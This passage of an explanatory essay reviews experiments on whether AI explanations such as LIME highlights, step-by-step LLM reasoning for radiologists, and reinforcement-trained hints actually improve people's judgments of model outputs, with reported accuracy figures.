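2. If they can see the output, the explanation can't improve their knowledge of $f(x)$, or of whether the model is wrong, unless they bring some knowledge of the task themselves.

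The second result holds because, as Guo and colleagues point out, an explanation adds no information beyond what is in the input and the model. Chen and colleagues also assume that the output is the model's best guess, so the explanation can't contain a better answer. Someone who knows nothing about the task can therefore do no better than follow the model's output.

They illustrate this with an alien who can't read human language and has to sort news articles by topic. If an explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model connects this string of symbols with the sports category, and so predict the model's output better. But the alien still can't tell whether the article is really about sport.

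People with relevant knowledge can get more from an explanation. The students who saw LIME's explanations of the husky classifier knew that snow doesn't make an animal a wolf, so they could recognise that the classifier's reason was bad. The explanations helped because they showed that reason faithfully, but the students had to judge it themselves.

The participants in the matching experiment could read the articles, so the proof doesn't rule out a benefit from SHAP. But learning that "volcano" raised an article's score does little to help a reader judge the match. It is a sensible word to match, but it doesn't distinguish one article about the volcano from another.

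Explanations don't always help with tasks about the model either. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), crowdworkers guessed whether a BERT classifier would call a hotel review genuine or fake, then edited the review to make the classifier less confident. During practice, they saw highlights that changed as they edited, but they had no highlights in the test. The last two columns show the average fall in the classifier's confidence, in percentage points.

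| Explanation during practice | Correct guesses | Fall in practice | Fall in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4% | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| Weights from a linear imitation of BERT | 60.5% | 22.6 | 14.9 |
| The same weights, with lists of typical words | 55.7% | 29.9 | 23.6 |

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses. In the test, only the version with word lists clearly helped people steer the classifier. This version showed the 20 words that most strongly suggested each class, according to a simple linear model trained to imitate BERT. The lists described how the classifier behaved in general, which people could apply to a new review, whereas LIME and integrated gradients explained one review at a time.

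### Experiments in which explanations helped

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 radiologists on 20 cases each. Some worked without AI. Others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). Perceived helpfulness was again similar across the groups.

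Better advice may account for part of the 7.2-point advantage, because GPT-4 was right on 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The advantage remained when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this difference in accuracy, but it was not statistically significant on the cases where all formats were equally right or equally wrong.

The reasoning helped radiologists catch more errors than the list of five diagnoses did, but not clearly more than a diagnosis alone. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 30% of the time when they saw the reasoning, and between 25% and 31% of the time when they saw only the diagnosis.

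An explanation can also raise average accuracy just by making people accept more answers from a model that is usually right. In *HoT* (2025), people checked a language model's answers with or without highlights on the supporting facts. With highlights, they took nearly 25% less time and their accuracy on correct answers rose from 78.8% to 84.5%, but they were worse at recognising wrong answers. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model also made people rely more on its answers and miss more of the wrong ones. In the matching experiment, such trust would reduce accuracy most on the hard questions, where the wrong article usually had the highest score.

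In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained explanations directly to help people judge whether a person or an AI had written a short post. The explanations were hints about what to look for and didn't state the model's verdict. The team collected 21,263 decisions from people who had seen such hints and trained a program to predict those decisions. They then trained a language model to write hints that the program predicted would lead people to the correct answer.

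In the final experiment, with 1,277 people, accuracy was 63.8% with hints trained on people's decisions, 51.2% with hints from the untrained model and 50.2% with no hints. Shu's team also trained hints on people's preferences. People preferred these to ordinary hints 62.2% of the time, but they were at least eight points less accurate with them than with the hints trained on decisions.

This doesn't contradict the proof by Chen and colleagues, which applies when people can already see the model's output. Here people got information from the model only through the hints. A version of the model trained to give its own verdict was right 85.6% of the time, so showing people that verdict might have helped much more. The comparison between hints is also slightly less reliable than in a fully randomised experiment, because the website did not run all the conditions at the same time.

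Shu and colleagues also tried replacing the human decisions in training with those of a language model told to act as a participant. With the original hints, the model was right 76.4% of the time and people 51.3%. Hints trained on the model's decisions raised people's accuracy to only 55.2%. Shu and colleagues suspect that the model could already recognise AI-written text and so didn't need the same help as people.
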